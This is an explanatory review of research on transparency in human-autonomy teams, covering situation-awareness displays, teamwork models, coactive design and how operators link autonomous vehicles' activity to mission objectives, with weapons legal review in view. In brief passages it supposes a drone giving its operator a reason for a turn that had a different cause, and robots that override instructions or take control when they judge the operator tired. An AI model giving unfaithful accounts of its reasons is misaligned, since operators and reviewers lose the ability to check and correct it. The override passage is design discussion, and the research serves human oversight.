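# Transparency in human-autonomy teams: how operators track mission objectives, and what this offers legal review of weapons

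## What an operator needs to see, and why

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to complete a shared mission. An autonomous system, often called an "agent" in the research literature, is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions towards a goal that people have given it. Examples include a drone that plans its own search pattern and software that proposes routes for a convoy. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the system during the mission. Transparency is how far the system lets the operator see what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next.

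Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms goes back decades, while the study of machines as team members is newer. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found 76 articles that met their criteria for a study of such teams. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, lists the criteria: two or more members work interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one of them is an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* is stricter, describing teaming as the most interdependent form of collaboration, with an element of social bonding. By that measure, an operator who watches three drones on a screen is hardly in a team. The looser definition suits the question of what an operator must see, which arises as soon as a person depends on a machine's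 decisions.

The field has grown since. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with military and defence operations among the larger areas of application. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust, then explainability and transparency. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, so their counts show what researchers have studied more than what they have established.

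### Supervising instead of operating

On 13 May 2025 the Limburg-Noord fire brigade in the Netherlands sent its remote-controlled robot to a fire for the first time. The robot fought the fire from outside a large shop, then entered parts of the building that hazardous substances had made too dangerous for firefighters (Verhagen, 2026, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*). A person steered it throughout. The brigade would like a more autonomous robot because steering by camera gets harder in smoke and adds to an already heavy workload.

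A firefighter who steers a robot by remote control knows why it turns left. If the robot selects its own path, she has more time and attention for other work, but she has to learn the reason for a turn from the robot's display, or guess. An autonomous system therefore has to show its operator what it is trying to do, which a tool has little need to do because its user decides that from moment to moment.

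Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, make the same distinction with two aviation examples. A pilot readily sets heading and altitude on an autopilot but would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, although the pilot's life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases. They argue that the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will help when needed. They also trace the unease to social instincts that evolved through group foraging and warfare, but this explanation is more speculative, and the point about checking doesn't depend on it.

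There is no sharp line between automation and autonomy. Lyons and colleagues say the distinction depends partly on the observer, since machines of both kinds run on algorithms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, held in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, and preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities. At that time people still operated the vast majority of the department's unmanned vehicles remotely. Ten years later, Verhagen still describes agents in emergency response, healthcare and defence as often under direct human control. For the operator, the useful measure is how well she can predict the machine's next action without help from a display.

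An operator "in the loop" confirms or refuses actions before the system carries them out, while an operator "on the loop" lets the system act and steps in when necessary. The Defense Science Board described on-the-loop weapons as allowing a person to intervene and, if needed, end the engagement, except in certain time-critical attacks. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for military settings, says that people should not be expected to step in before an error happens when operations run very fast or involve too much data to handle manually. They may only be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. The displays therefore need to differ, because an operator with time to intervene needs to learn of an action before it is too late to stop it, while an operator of a faster system needs to know whether it should keep running.

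### Awareness, trust and workload

Psychologists call an operator's grasp of events situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition from 1988, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. An operator might perceive that a drone has 30 per cent of its battery left, comprehend that this is too little to finish the search and fly home, and project that the drone will turn back within ten minutes. Awareness at one level does not guarantee awareness at the next, so an operator who reads the battery gauge correctly may still not expect the drone to turn back.

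To have situation awareness, the operator of an autonomous system has to keep track of the system's status, its likely performance and the information it is using, as well as the weather and terrain. Endsley later gathered 47 studies, some of them military, in which situation awareness predicted performance. The count doesn't show how many other studies found no such link, but the finding recurs across enough fields to make awareness a sensible target for design. In 2014, the US Army researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues published a three-level model, based on situation awareness, of what a system should report.

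An operator's awareness affects their trust in the system. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines trust as a person's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its defined tasks and goals. That trust needs to be calibrated, so that the operator relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. For example, an operator might accept a drone's route over open country that its maps cover well, but reject its route through a town where half the streets have changed. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) warn in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that poor calibration can end in catastrophic failure, through either misuse (relying on a system that is failing) or disuse (ignoring one that would have helped).

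This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. In an experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, participants complied twice as often with a path planner's advice once they could see why it proposed to re-route an unmanned aircraft. Their trust in the planner also stopped predicting whether they complied. Perhaps they had begun to judge the advice by its reasons instead of by their general trust in the planner, which would be an example of calibration. But the doubling is an improvement only if the advice was sound, because a display could also double compliance with bad advice.

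Workload is the share of an operator's attention and mental capacity that her tasks take up. An operator who is answering the radio while watching four video feeds can miss a low-battery warning on her screen. Workload therefore limits transparency, because an operator may not notice everything the system displays.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Operators showed this bias when RoboLeader, an experimental software agent that acted as an intermediary between one person and a group of robots, ran at a high level of autonomy. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues treat the bias as a form of over-trust and say that highly reliable systems, inexperienced operators and high workloads encourage it. Teams usually introduce autonomy because the machines are reliable and the people are overloaded, so the bias is most likely in the teams that have the most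 to gain from autonomy.

### Four words that sources mix

Writers on this subject use "transparency", "observability", "explainability" and "interpretability" in overlapping and sometimes contradictory ways, but the four terms mean different things. To see how they differ, suppose a search drone leaves its planned route and turns east.

| Word | What it refers to | The drone's turn |
|---|---|---|
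| Transparency | What reaches the operator | The screen shows the new route, the reason for it and the new arrival time |
| Observability | What someone can infer from the system's outputs | An engineer works out from the flight track and sensor logs that the drone is avoiding strong wind |
| Explainability | The reasons given for a decision | A message reads "re-routed: wind above limit" |
| Interpretability | Understanding of the model's internal workings | An analyst traces which parts of the drone's software produced the turn, and how |

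A drone can score well on one row and badly on another. If it records everything but displays only a moving dot, an engineer can reconstruct the flight later, but the operator sees only the drone's position during the flight. The drone can also give the operator a reason for a turn that had a different cause. Such an explanation is not faithful, because a faithful explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour.

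Chen and her colleagues defined transparency in 2014 as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) repeats this definition. Because it describes the interface, a neural network that nobody can interpret may still have a fairly transparent display, at least for its plans and progress. The display of a simple rule-based program may be opaque even if any engineer could read the code.

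Others define these terms differently. The National Academies divide transparency into "display transparency", a real-time view of what the system is doing, and explainability, which covers the logic behind an action after the fact. Verhagen separates transparency from explainability by function. Transparency discloses information, and explainability clarifies it by showing causes and connections. Disclosing that a rescue robot will save children first is transparency, and adding that children are the most vulnerable is explainability. He also found the published definitions nearly circular, since each of the main terms is defined somewhere as how understandable the system is. He treats "interpretability" as a property of the user, meaning how well she can understand what the system discloses. Doran and colleagues, whom he discusses, apply the word to systems whose users can see and study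 how inputs become outputs, which is closer to the sense in the table.

In control engineering, a system is "observable" if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. The Defense Science Board used "observability" more loosely, to mean a machine's ability to make relevant information available to its teammates. This is close to the table's definition of transparency.

"Transparent" is the term most likely to mislead. In computing, it often describes something that works unnoticed, such as disk encryption that the user never sees happen. Some writers on interface design likewise call a tool transparent when its user can focus on the task without noticing the tool. In this sense, a perfectly transparent autopilot is one the pilot has forgotten about, which is nearly the opposite of what an operator needs. A specification that asks only for "transparent operation" could produce either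 a system whose workings the operator can see or one the operator doesn't notice.

Showing and explaining also suit different times. The National Academies committee judged that in fast military work people will decide mainly from the live display. Long explanations need spare attention, so they belong before a decision or in a review afterwards, where they improve the operator's understanding for next time. The committee also reports a more sceptical position from Miller (2021), that operators in demanding conditions may be too busy to evaluate the system at all, so transparency has to come from training and briefings beforehand and debriefings later. The committee left the matter to further research. Both positions could be right for different missions, since an operator supervising a six-hour sea search has more time to evaluate the system than one under missile attack.

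### The barriers of 2016

The Defense Science Board gave the problem its best-known military statement when it listed six barriers to trust in autonomous systems:

- The machine senses and reasons differently from people. It may draw on other sensors and data than its human teammates, and reach its answer by a path that no person would take.
- It may fail to detect changes in itself or its surroundings, such as jammed communications, false satellite-navigation signals, or conditions outside those it was built for.
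- It offers low observability, predictability, directability and auditability. Teammates cannot see enough of its present state, anticipate its next action, correct or stop it in time, or reconstruct its reasoning later.
- People and machine have a low mutual understanding of common goals.
- Interfaces are ineffective. Pointing and clicking is slow when a situation is urgent.
- Some systems learn, and in time they outgrow the tests that cleared them for use.

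The list reflects an advisory panel's judgement and does not measure how much each barrier contributes. Later, in 2018, Chen and her co-authors singled out two entries, the third and the one about goals. Chen did so again in her 2021 presentation for the Army Research Laboratory.

Airliner accidents illustrate why the entry about goals matters. In many of the automation-related accidents of the 1990s, the Board noted, the crew and the flight computer were pursuing different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the glide slope, the descent path to the runway, while the computer was executing a go-around, breaking off the landing and climbing away. Each action made sense for its own goal. A display of speed and altitude alone would show the crew that something was wrong, but not that the computer had a different goal. Better crew training can help, but the Board thought future systems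 might also need more information about the operator's goals.

During a mission, an operator therefore needs to see how the system's activity compares with the mission objectives. These are the results the mission must achieve and the limits it must respect, stated so that someone can check progress. Auditability concerns review after the mission, for which the Board asked for an "immutable, comprehensible record of the reasoning" behind a machine's decisions and actions.

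Such a record would also interest lawyers. They apply international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, to particular attacks and to a weapon before it is fielded, in a weapons review. Like the operator and her commander, they have to find out what a system does, towards which objective and on what information. The questions are whether the operator can tell if the mission is on course, and whether a lawyer can use the same information.

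## What the system should report

An operator judges whether a mission is on course largely from what the system shows her, so its designers have to decide what it should show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts this information into three levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The paper's model, known as SAT, also draws on a way of describing software by its beliefs, desires and intentions, and on J. D. Lee's proposal that operators should see a system's purpose, process and performance in a simplified form.

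### The three levels

The table follows one imaginary drone, which is searching the sea for a missing boat and has just turned east off its planned route.

| SAT level | The operator's question | Data the system must hold | Sample message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current actions and plans | What is it doing, and what is it trying to achieve? | Position, battery, condition of its sensors, current goal, progress, planned route | "Searching sector 4, 60% covered. Battery 55%. Turning east to search the eastern strip first." |
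| 2. Reasoning and constraints | Why this plan? | The limits it plans around, such as wind, battery and no-fly zones, and the options it compared | "Wind on the western strip is above the 40 km/h limit. Waiting would use too much battery." |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What will happen if it carries on? | A method for calculating future position, battery use and time, with the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Eastern strip complete between 14:35 and 14:50. Battery at landing 15–25%. Western strip may stay unsearched if the wind holds." |

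Much of the level 1 information can be shown on a map. FLEX-IT, a prototype control screen for unmanned vehicles that Chen and colleagues describe, draws a possible route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan, so she can tell a proposal from a decision at a glance. Readings such as fuel and speed are more useful when shown with their limits, for instance as fuel remaining out of a full tank, because otherwise she has to remember what counts as low.

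The reasons for a plan are harder to draw, because a map can show the edges of a no-fly zone but has no obvious way to show that a drone carries the wrong camera. In one design in the 2014 report, by Kilgore and Voshell, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator who wonders why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle can see that it would arrive early but without the right equipment. Kilgore and Voshell also proposed showing the fuel tank as a grid of blocks, with a line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would take the vehicle below the line, the blocks beyond it turn red.

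Level 2 also includes what the system lacks. The Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot, marks its possible routes with icons for needs, hazards and helpful conditions. A blue icon with a radio mast means the robot needs more information about signal strength. A hazard icon may mean that rough ground could overheat the robot, and a green eye means a clear line of sight.

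Designers can interpret differently how much reasoning level 2 requires. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, used a level 1 screen that ranked vehicles for a task and a level 2 screen that added the calculation of two of their scores. Another designer might also list the rejected plans and the reason for rejecting each, and that display would still be labelled level 2.

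For level 3, the system has to predict what will happen. The squad robot's display shows how fast the robot has used its resources and what that implies for the rest of the mission. IMPACT, a planning system for one operator with several air, ground or sea vehicles, could give each vehicle a row on a timeline, with bars whose length shows how long each task will take. The operator could then see when a plan that looks fine for one drone leaves no vehicle free for the next task.

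The SAT levels don't have to build on one another. In Endsley's account, people project events from what they have perceived and understood, but Chen and colleagues say a system can be transparent without showing all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough for a decision. That seems right for a routine choice, but it can hide faults. If a faulty wind sensor made the drone turn, an operator who saw only the turn and the new arrival time would have no reason to suspect the sensor.

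Chen and her co-authors wanted operators' trust to be calibrated, not simply higher, so a display that shows that a planner is unreliable should lower the operator's trust in it. They also count a less obvious case as a failure, when the operator rightly rejects a plan but replaces it with another bad one. To prevent that, a display has to help the operator find a better plan as well as spot a poor one.

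### Uncertain data and uncertain forecasts

Suppose the drone predicts that it will land with 20 per cent of its battery left. The prediction could be wrong because the drone's data are wrong, for example if its wind reading is an hour old. It could also be wrong even if every reading was correct, because the wind might pick up on the way home. The operator can reduce uncertainty in the data by taking a new reading or getting one from another aircraft. A new reading can't remove the uncertainty in the forecast, so she allows for it by keeping some battery in reserve or bringing the drone home early. If the drone reports only "confidence 70%", she can't tell which kind of uncertainty she needs to deal with.

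The SAT model blurs this difference. The 2014 version places uncertainty at level 3, as a property of predictions, yet the squad robot's missing information about signal strength appears at level 2. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a later version of the robot's display, which puts auras around icons to show uncertainty about the on-screen information, separately from the robot's predictions. Experimenters have since tended to treat uncertainty as an addition to the three levels. This is more sensible, since a position, a reason and a forecast can each be uncertain.

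A system may also misjudge a situation even when its data are good. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* describes a second model trained to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the first is to be right. Designers can set a threshold so that the system decides alone in high-scoring cases and has less autonomy in the rest. But the score is also a prediction from a trained model, so it should be trusted least in situations unlike those in the model's training data.

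There are several ways to put uncertainty on a screen:

- A band around a projected path can widen where the vehicle's progress is less certain. This suits a forecast.
- Green, yellow and red labels can rate the reliability of each input, such as a weather report that has gone out of date. This suits data.
- Icons can change in opacity, size, tidiness or distance from a centre point as uncertainty grows.
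- A composite icon can pack several judgements into one symbol. One such design, DICON, combines five, including known risk, disagreement about the risk and the quality of the evidence. Chen and colleagues warn that it has too many combinations to memorise, and that two icons with different meanings can look nearly identical.

Each visual feature needs one meaning across the whole display, but some of these techniques use the same feature for different things. Kilgore and Voshell used size to show arrival time and opacity to show suitability, while the squad robot's designers considered using both to show uncertainty. On a screen that combined the two schemes, an operator couldn't tell whether a faint drone had the wrong camera or an uncertain position.

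Plain numbers can also mislead. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. People also choose differently when the same probability is given as a chance of loss instead of success, and they tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest ranges instead of single probabilities, graphics for comparing options, and special training for very high or low values. They concede that research on the best format is "anything but clear". In one air-traffic study they cite, showing the spread of error around speed and heading helped, but adding a projected path made no significant difference.

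They also advise military designers to express outcomes as mission success instead of possible failure. This is harder to accept as neutral reporting, because if the wording changes what operators choose, whoever picks it is partly steering the decision. Showing both the success and failure figures would take little space, although an operator might still attend to only one.

### The 2018 extension

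In 2018, Chen and colleagues argued that one-way reporting was no longer enough for machines that share decisions with people. Their paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, adds two kinds of transparency to the model. Teamwork transparency covers who is responsible for what, which tasks the person and machine share, and what the system has recorded about its teammate's role. Two-way transparency means that the operator's goals, reasons and constraints also reach the system.

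Suppose the drone avoids a stretch of water because its map marks a firing range there, but the operator has heard that the range is closed today. If the screen shows this constraint, she can notice that it no longer applies. Otherwise, she might never learn that the drone is leaving a safe area unsearched. If the system also accepts corrections, she can tell it to ignore the range and keep its other limits, instead of having to take over the route herself.

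The squad robot is a modest example of a system that tracks its human teammates. Its display shows what the robot has inferred about the squad's current actions, so the soldiers can catch a wrong inference, for instance if the robot has registered a halt for rest when they have taken cover.

The extension also links the three levels in loops. In the paper's example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree first determines which obstacles matter and which outcomes are possible. An obstruction on the way changes the predicted result. After reaching the tree, the vehicle uses what it has learned to plan a clearer route to the sign, but gets stuck in mud. Because its actual state no longer matches its prediction, it adopts a new goal of getting out, which brings new constraints and predictions.

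A display designer may therefore leave out a level, but the levels on the screen must update together. If the drone's route changes at once and its predicted landing time updates a minute later, the operator spends that minute looking at the new route with the old route's landing time. The 2018 model also lets the operator intervene at each stage, by changing the plan, questioning a reason or supplying a fact that alters the forecast. In practice, each part of the display needs a control beside it.

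This part of the model is still a design argument, because the studies behind the paper tested information flowing from machine to person, and the squad robot did not yet have controls for human input. The authors limited the extension to systems that can learn from human input or at least interpret it. They considered a chat box for IMPACT's laboratory version but noted that it would require either thorough operator training or software that handled ordinary language reliably. Language models have since made the second option much more realistic, but a fluent reply does not show that the system has changed its plan as the operator intended.

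### Lyons's model

Much of the teamwork part has a precedent. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, objected that researchers had reduced transparency to explanations of odd behaviour, reliability figures and accounts of how a system analyses data. Lyons, then at the US Air Force's basic-research office, proposed six "models", by which he means bodies of information that person and robot should share. Four concern the robot and its surroundings:

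- The intentional model covers what designers built the robot for and the general rules by which it deals with people. If it can override an instruction, users should learn beforehand that this is possible, when it might happen and why.
- The task model covers the current goal, progress, mistakes, and how well the robot can perform in the present conditions.
- The analytical model covers the principles behind its decisions, including its sources of data.
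- The environment model covers terrain, weather, possible hostility and time limits.

The task model helps an operator interpret behaviour that could mean different things. Lyons describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. The hovering makes sense if the robot reports that it is checking a victim for signs of life, but something has probably gone wrong if it reports that it is returning to base. His example for the analytical model is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensor data. An operator who knows this, and also knows that someone has compromised the ground sensors, can take more control of the robot's navigation even if the robot has not detected the tampering.

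The other two kinds of information concern the human side. The teamwork model records who does which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human-state model covers the person's workload, emotions and physical condition. A robot that detects overload might offer to do more, and one that detects dangerous fatigue might raise an alarm or even take control, as some systems in cars do. The intentional model matters most when the human-state model is in use, because an operator would need to know before the mission that her drone could take control if it classed her as tired.

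Lyons leaves some of this information off the screen because users can learn the robot's purpose and analytical principles in training, and its limits in particular conditions through exercises with it. He also warns against relying on studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who know a robot well may respond to it quite differently. An expert's screen can therefore omit some information that a newcomer needs. In a follow-up, Lyons and Havig acknowledged that it was still an open question how to represent information so that people and machines share awareness and intent.

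### Coactive design

While Chen and Lyons begin with kinds of information, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, begin with the work and ask where person and machine depend on each other. Some of these dependencies are hard, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object alone. Others are soft, meaning that help isn't necessary but makes the work faster or more reliable. For example, a teammate meets a soft dependency by mentioning that it has started to rain.

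The designer then supports the chosen dependencies through three properties, each of which applies to people as well as machines:

- Observability means making relevant parts of one's status, and one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, available to others.
- Predictability means acting in ways that others can rely on when they plan their own actions.
- Directability means being able to influence what others do, and being open to their influence.

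An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and directability as the two characteristics to design in from the beginning. In that paper, observability included information about what the machine will do next, which Johnson and colleagues treat separately as predictability.

Their method uses an interdependence analysis table, in which the designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each requires. For every possible division of labour, she grades how well the main performer can do the task and how much each teammate could help. In an example from earlier work by Terrence Fong, a robot can steer around obstacles but can't reliably judge whether it could drive over one. A person can help with that judgement only if they can see the obstacle, the robot predictably asks before going on, and the answer changes what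 the robot does. Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose. The team first automated the grasp and lift with a recorded sequence of actions, but this failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to do so. They then made the sequence pause at each step and display the next action, which made it observable and predictable. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort, so they finally let her change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the task, the team used about 50 such sequences, half of them without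 intervention. Eight sequences failed, and the team recovered each time.

The team won the contest with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This result doesn't show how much the design method contributed, since the teams also differed in their walking software, operators and much else. The authors acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same displays without the method. The history of the hose task is better evidence, because it shows why seeing a problem was of limited use until the operator could also act on it.

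### What each approach adds

The approaches overlap a good deal. All of them cover the machine's current activity, and Chen's 2018 version includes both teamwork and human correction. The table therefore lists what distinguishes each approach, using the sea-search drone as the example.

| Approach | Requirement that the others omit or leave vague | For the search drone |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, from Chen and colleagues | A forecast of the result, with its likelihood and uncertainty | "Battery at landing 15–25%" |
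| Lyons | The purpose the machine was built for, its rules for overriding people, and the operator's emotional and physical state | The operator learns in training that the drone will turn back on low battery even if she orders it to continue |
| Coactive design, from Johnson and colleagues | A procedure for working out who needs to see, predict or direct what, task by task | The drone often mistakes wave crests for debris, so it must send the operator a picture and wait for her answer |

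A designer could first use the coactive analysis to find out which decisions the operator contributes to, then use SAT to check that she has the action, reason and forecast for each. Lyons's categories would help identify what she should know before the mission starts. Even then, a display could serve the operator well during the mission but leave no record for anyone who investigates the mission later, because Johnson and colleagues' framework omits auditability, the fourth property on the Defense Science Board's list.

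### How much, when, and whether it is true

SAT and Lyons's model classify information. A designer who has filled every category still has to decide how much to show and when, and make sure that it is true.

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays gave more information, and called for experiments to test this and for comparisons across kinds of mission. Lyons warned that too much information, or an unintuitive display, could confuse and frustrate users. Neither specifies how much information is enough. Johnson and colleagues come closest. They tell designers to provide sufficient observability, predictability and directability, rather than to maximise or minimise them. Information is sufficient if it supports a dependency that the designer has chosen to support. This rule is useful, but it depends on the designer's analysis. A designer who overestimates the robot's abilities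 will conclude that the operator needs to see very little.

SAT is weaker on timing. Fong's robot asks when it is uncertain and decides for itself if no answer comes in time, but SAT has no equivalent rule. Chen and her co-authors replied in 2018 that the information must be dynamic and suit the operator's role, and that two-way communication would let operators state their needs and avoid being given too much. However, an overloaded operator has little time to explain what she needs.

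*Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, examines the gap between the awareness a person has and the awareness the task requires. Both vary with the person, the robot and the context. Awareness can be late, lost, inaccurate, incomplete or excessive, with consequences that range from delayed and missed actions to confusion and fatigue. These categories cover problems that SAT has no terms for, such as a correct message that arrives too late or a complete one that nobody has time to read. To use them, a designer must still work out how much awareness each moment of a mission requires.

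Truth is the hardest of the three to ensure by design. Chen and colleagues require accurate status information so that operators can compare the facts behind a plan with the known state of the system. The contest robot's display made this comparison easy. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one in the camera image, and the virtual hose drifted away from the real one when the robot's estimate of its position was off. She could see the error and drag the virtual hose back, which the team did 34 times after first placing it.

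This worked because the camera gave her a second source to compare with the robot's estimate. She has no similar way to check the message that the drone turned east because of the wind. A weather report could confirm that the wind was strong, but not that it caused the turn. If the drone's planner works through an explicit list of constraints, an engineer can check which one produced the turn, but a system that has learned its behaviour from data may have no such list.

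## Linking system activity to mission objectives

An operator can see where every robot is, what each one is doing and why, and still not know whether the mission is succeeding. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest, a single supervisor worked with a team of robots. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), which describes one entrant's system, gives the aim as sending as many distinct findings as possible to the base station in the time allowed. A robot could search a tunnel perfectly and add nothing to that total because it was out of radio contact. Its route, battery level and growing map would look equally good whether or not its findings reached the base station.

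Linking activity to objectives is harder with more vehicles, because an objective often depends on all of them together. For example, one operator might supervise six unarmed vehicles that guard a port. Their patrol routes could all turn away from the harbour gate at the same moment, leaving it unwatched. No status light would change, because each vehicle would still be following its route exactly. Other objectives, such as returning with enough fuel, depend on what happens later.

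To connect the vehicles' activity with the mission, someone has to work down from the purpose to the tasks, and the display then has to work back up. For the port, the steps could be:

1. State the purpose. The commander wants no unknown boat to reach the fuel berths before someone has looked at it.
2. Break the purpose into objectives and limits. The vehicles must watch the gate, inspect unknown boats quickly, and keep enough fuel to come home.
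3. Attach a measure and a required level to each. At least one camera must have the gate in view for 95% of each hour. A vehicle must inspect an unknown boat within 10 minutes of the first sighting. Every vehicle must return with at least 20% of its fuel.
4. Map every task to an objective. Vehicle 4's patrol of the eastern channel serves gate coverage. If a task serves no objective, either the task is unnecessary or somebody forgot to write an objective down.
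5. Forecast each measure under the current plan, and again whenever the plan or the situation changes.
6. Flag departures while there is still time to do something about them.

Software can do much of the work in the last three steps. The first three need human judgement, and an error in any of them affects every step that follows, because a display can only warn about objectives that someone has entered.

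### Intent, plays and levels

Armed forces use commander's intent, a short statement of a mission's purpose and desired end state, to guide people when the plan no longer fits. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) quotes a related US Army description from 1997 of how a commander visualises an operation. The commander works out the current state, pictures the desired end state, and then pictures the events that lead from one to the other.

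Intent deliberately leaves out the method. If fog blocks the cameras' view at the gate, a human crew who know the purpose might move back to the fuel berths, even though this breaks the patrol plan. A vehicle that has only the 95% figure would keep circling in the fog. This difference matters most when a vehicle has lost contact and can rely only on its instructions and the limits set before launch. But no program can calculate progress towards a sentence about unknown boats, so the measures have to be used instead.

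Intent can also change during a mission. Cha and her co-authors describe the psychologist Gary Klein's "Flexecution" model, in which people revise their goals based on what they learn while carrying out the plan. If forty fishing boats return at dusk and the system can't meet its inspection objective, the operator may need to change that objective.

Once the objectives exist, the operator needs a way to assign work to them. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), supervisors could do this directly by sending a Boston Dynamics Spot robot to a chosen point, after which it went back to exploring on its own. A waypoint is quick to give, but it doesn't record why the operator chose it. The software can confirm that the robot arrived but can't check whether the visit was useful.

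The human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman borrowed a different approach from team sports. In their "playbook", the operator calls a play by name, as a coach would, and the software fills in the details from a model of tasks that it shares with her. At the port, she might call "inspect boat" and leave the rest to the planner. She might also specify that vehicle 4 should go and must stay 50 metres away, and the planner would then work within those limits or report that it can't. Each play breaks down into smaller tasks, so the tasks are linked to an objective as soon as she calls the play.

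The playbook lets her choose how much to delegate. Miller and Parasuraman recognised that specifying every detail increases her workload, while leaving details open makes the vehicles' behaviour harder to predict. If she leaves details open, she needs to see how the planner filled them in. Someone must also have written a suitable play in advance. A port team with plays for patrolling and inspecting may have none for a swimmer in the water.

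While a playbook organises the operator's requests, ecological interface design organises the information she sees. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed it for complex systems such as industrial plants. Its main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at several levels, usually five, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Level names vary between authors, so the table uses plain ones. It traces the effects of a broken camera up through the port's hierarchy.

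| Level | The port | When vehicle 4's camera fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No unknown boat reaches the fuel berths before someone has looked at it | A boat could slip through during a gap |
| Priorities and measures | Gate coverage, inspection time, fuel reserve | Forecast coverage drops below 95% |
| General functions | Watching, inspecting, refuelling | One vehicle fewer for watching and inspecting |
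| Equipment | Cameras, engines and radios, with their ranges and speeds | Vehicle 4 can move and relay messages but can't see |
| Physical condition and layout | Positions of the vehicles, gate and berths | Cracked lens, 300 metres east of the gate |

An operator can read up from any row to see why that item matters, or down to see how the system achieves it or what has gone wrong. If coverage falls, she can trace the drop to the lens. She can also see that vehicle 4 is still useful as a radio relay, which a plain "vehicle 4 fault" message would not show.

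Some evidence suggests that such displays help. Cha and her co-authors describe an interface that Greg Jamieson designed for the petrochemical industry, which grouped information by physical parts, functions and tasks. Operators who used it scored higher and diagnosed faults better than those using the existing display. Cha and her co-authors also describe RAPTOR, a command display for Army operations that shows details such as ammunition, weapons and vehicle speed. But the petrochemical result may not carry over fully to a military mission. Physical laws connect the levels of a plant, so a blocked pipe has predictable effects. In the port, the effect of a gap in coverage depends on whether someone in a boat wants to use it.

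Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, come closest to showing the whole link between system activity and mission objectives on one screen. They start from the SAT levels, which they say don't settle how to highlight changes. Their "Goal Terrain" displays goals and subgoals, the dependencies between them, the differences between plan and reality, and an updated chance of reaching each goal. In their example, one soldier, two ground robots and a drone must clear a suspicious package from a road before a convoy arrives. The drone can search for a remote detonator or watch for enemy fighters, but not both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the system shows how this affects the convoy's arrival and offers alternatives, such as bringing in more equipment or diverting the convoy. It gives each option's projected result first, then the details. The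 idea is sensible, but Carraway and colleagues left building and testing the interface to later work.

### From ordinary language to tasks

A commander would rather say "keep an eye on the gate, but get someone over to that trawler" than fill in a form. Language models can convert such an order into a list of objectives, limits and tasks in a fixed format. Conventional software can then check the list against its data, for example to see whether any vehicle has enough fuel to reach the trawler. The conversion is the weak point because the commander hasn't said how much gate coverage to give up, and a model that has to fill in a number may supply a plausible one that nobody chose.

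*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for machines that assess their own competence. In one scenario, a supervisor revises her instructions to a self-driving delivery truck. The framework would lower the truck's rating for alignment with her intent, however well it drives, because a language interpreter could turn the new instructions into the wrong planning problem. The paper also suggests that language models could help by drawing out a user's goals and confirming them.

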